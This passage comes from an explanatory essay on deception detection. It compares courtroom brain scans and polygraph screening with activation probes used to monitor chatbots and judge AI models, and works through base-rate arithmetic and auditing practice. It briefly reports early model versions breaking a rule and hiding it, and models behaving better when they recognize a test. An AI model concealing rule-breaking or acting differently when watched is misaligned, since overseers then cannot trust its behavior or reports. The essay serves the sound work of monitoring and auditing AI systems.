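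Later courts don't seem to have reopened the question of whether to admit lie-detection brain scans. *Advanced neuroimaging and criminal interrogation in lie detection*, a 2024 review, lists three American cases in which a party offered such a scan, and no judge admitted one, although the companies were still advertising them.

Judges had no general objection to brain scans. According to *Prospects of functional magnetic resonance imaging as lie detector*, scans of brain structure are now almost always part of the evidence at sentencing in capital cases. These scans can show a tumor or an injury directly, whereas a lie-detection scan shows blood flow, from which an expert has to infer dishonesty.

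### Why an accurate test can be wrong about most people it flags

Suppose an agency tests 10,000 employees, of whom 10 are lying, with a test that is 90% accurate for liars and truthful people alike. It catches 9 of the 10 liars. It also flags 10% of the 9,990 truthful employees, which is 999 people. The share of flagged people who are actually lying is

9 / (9 + 999) = 0.9%.

The test has performed at its stated accuracy, but more than 99% of the people it flags are innocent because the base rate, the share of liars among the people tested, is so low. If the agency tested 10,000 people and half were lying, it would flag 4,500 liars and 500 truthful people, so 90% of the flags would be right. Laboratory studies usually contain about as many lies as truths, so their accuracy figures don't show how a test will perform in routine screening.

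*The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (National Research Council, 2003), written for the US Department of Energy, found that polygraphs can tell lies from truth well above chance in investigations of a specific incident, but are too inaccurate to rely on for screening employees. It gave the example of 10,000 employees, 10 of them spies, who take a polygraph more accurate than the evidence supported. A threshold that caught 8 of the spies would also flag about 1,600 loyal employees. A stricter threshold would flag only about 40 loyal employees but miss 8 of the spies. The report also warned that an agency that trusts the test may stop watching the spies who passed.

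A second test helps if it makes different mistakes. In the first example, another test with the same accuracy and independent errors would leave about 8 liars and 100 truthful people flagged, so 7.5% of those flagged twice would be lying. But if truthful people fail because they are nervous, most will be nervous again, and retesting will clear few of them.

### Screening conversations with a chatbot

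A company that runs an activation readout on every conversation has the same problem on a larger scale. Suppose a chatbot has 10 million conversations in a day and deceives the user in 100 of them. A probe that catches 73% of deceptive replies and flags 1% of honest ones, about what Cooney and colleagues got for the standard probe on its original tests, would flag 73 real cases and almost 100,000 false ones. Fewer than one flag in a thousand would be correct. The probe would do worse on unfamiliar kinds of lies.

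Developers already use probes on live traffic, though mainly to catch dangerous requests rather than to judge a model's character. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a system in which classifiers that use little compute check every exchange and pass only suspicious ones to a classifier that uses more. Google DeepMind's *Building Production-Ready Probes for Gemini* (2026) reports that the company has deployed probes against misuse, and that probes trained on short texts can fail on long ones.

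A cascade adds a second test, which helps to the extent that the two tests make different mistakes. If the second test in the deception example kept 80% of the real cases and cleared 99% of the false ones, about 58 real cases and 1,000 false ones would remain. Reviewers could read that many conversations, but only about one flag in 18 would be right, so it would still be unfair to act against a user on one flag without further checks.

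### Judging one model

Testing a model as a whole is different, because testers can examine it millions of times, whereas Semrau had three scans. They can repeat the same question, and the model doesn't get tired or remember earlier sessions. If a reply looks suspicious, they can also return to the point just before it, change one detail and rerun the conversation from there.

This nearly eliminates random error. Suppose a deception probe flags 1.00% of a million conversations with one version of a model and 1.10% of a million with the next. The standard error of the difference is

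√(2 × 0.01 × 0.99 / 1,000,000) = 0.00014,

or 0.014 percentage points. The observed difference is about seven times that, so chance is a very unlikely explanation.

But the newer version may write more fiction, which sets off more false alarms. The number of real lies is also hard to estimate. If the false alarm rate in this setting might be anywhere from 0.9% to 1.0%, a flag rate of 1.00% could come from a model that never lies or from one that lies in about 1,400 of every million conversations. Testing more conversations won't narrow that range. Someone has to measure the false alarm rate more precisely by reading a sample of the flagged and unflagged conversations and establishing which contain lies.

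Developers publish some of their internal readings in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. In the card for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026), Anthropic described cases from training in which the model worked out that the answer to a math problem was 24 but kept writing 48, apparently in distress. Its activations showed that features associated with panic and anxiety were active. Researchers treated this as something to investigate and did not conclude that the model was suffering.

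A false lead does little harm when someone can check it, so a readout with many false alarms is still a useful source of leads. The polygraph similarly did better in investigating a known incident than in screening. The IAT's visitors also received a lead, but they had no practical way to check it.

Anthropic has also used readings to support conclusions from other tests. For the card on Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025), its researchers suppressed the model's internal representations of being in a test, because a model that recognizes a test may behave better than usual. The model then misbehaved more often in some tests. In the card for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026), Anthropic reported that features linked to concealment were active when early versions of the model broke a rule and hid it. The transcripts already showed the rule-breaking, so the readings were mainly evidence about whether the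 model was hiding it on purpose. The Sonnet experiment gives stronger evidence because the researchers changed the representations and saw the behavior change. The concealment features could have been active only because the model was representing the idea of concealment.

In the Semrau case, Laken scanned his client a third time after an unwelcome result, which he blamed on fatigue. A developer with a dozen readouts for deceit, each with several layers and thresholds, can also find one that gives a reassuring result without intending to mislead. The case suggests choosing the readout and threshold before looking at the new model and publishing every reading, which would remove most of the developer's freedom to pick a favorable result.

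Developers could go further and make a release depend on a reading, for example by not shipping a model whose deceit score is above some limit. The cards described here don't do this. Anthropic reported the readings alongside many behavioral tests. That is sensible for now, because a limit would need error rates measured on models like the one under test, and the known examples come mostly from planted traits and instructed lies. Courts kept out brain scans because they lacked such error rates.

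High and low deceit scores also call for different treatment. Investigating a high score may delay a release, but ending an investigation because of a low score may let a deceptive model reach the public. The defense offered brain scans as proof of honesty in both the Semrau and Smith cases, and a developer that cites a low score likewise has an interest in the result and control over the test. An outside auditor with access to the activations could choose the readouts instead and plant a few deceptive models among those being tested to check whether the readouts detect them.
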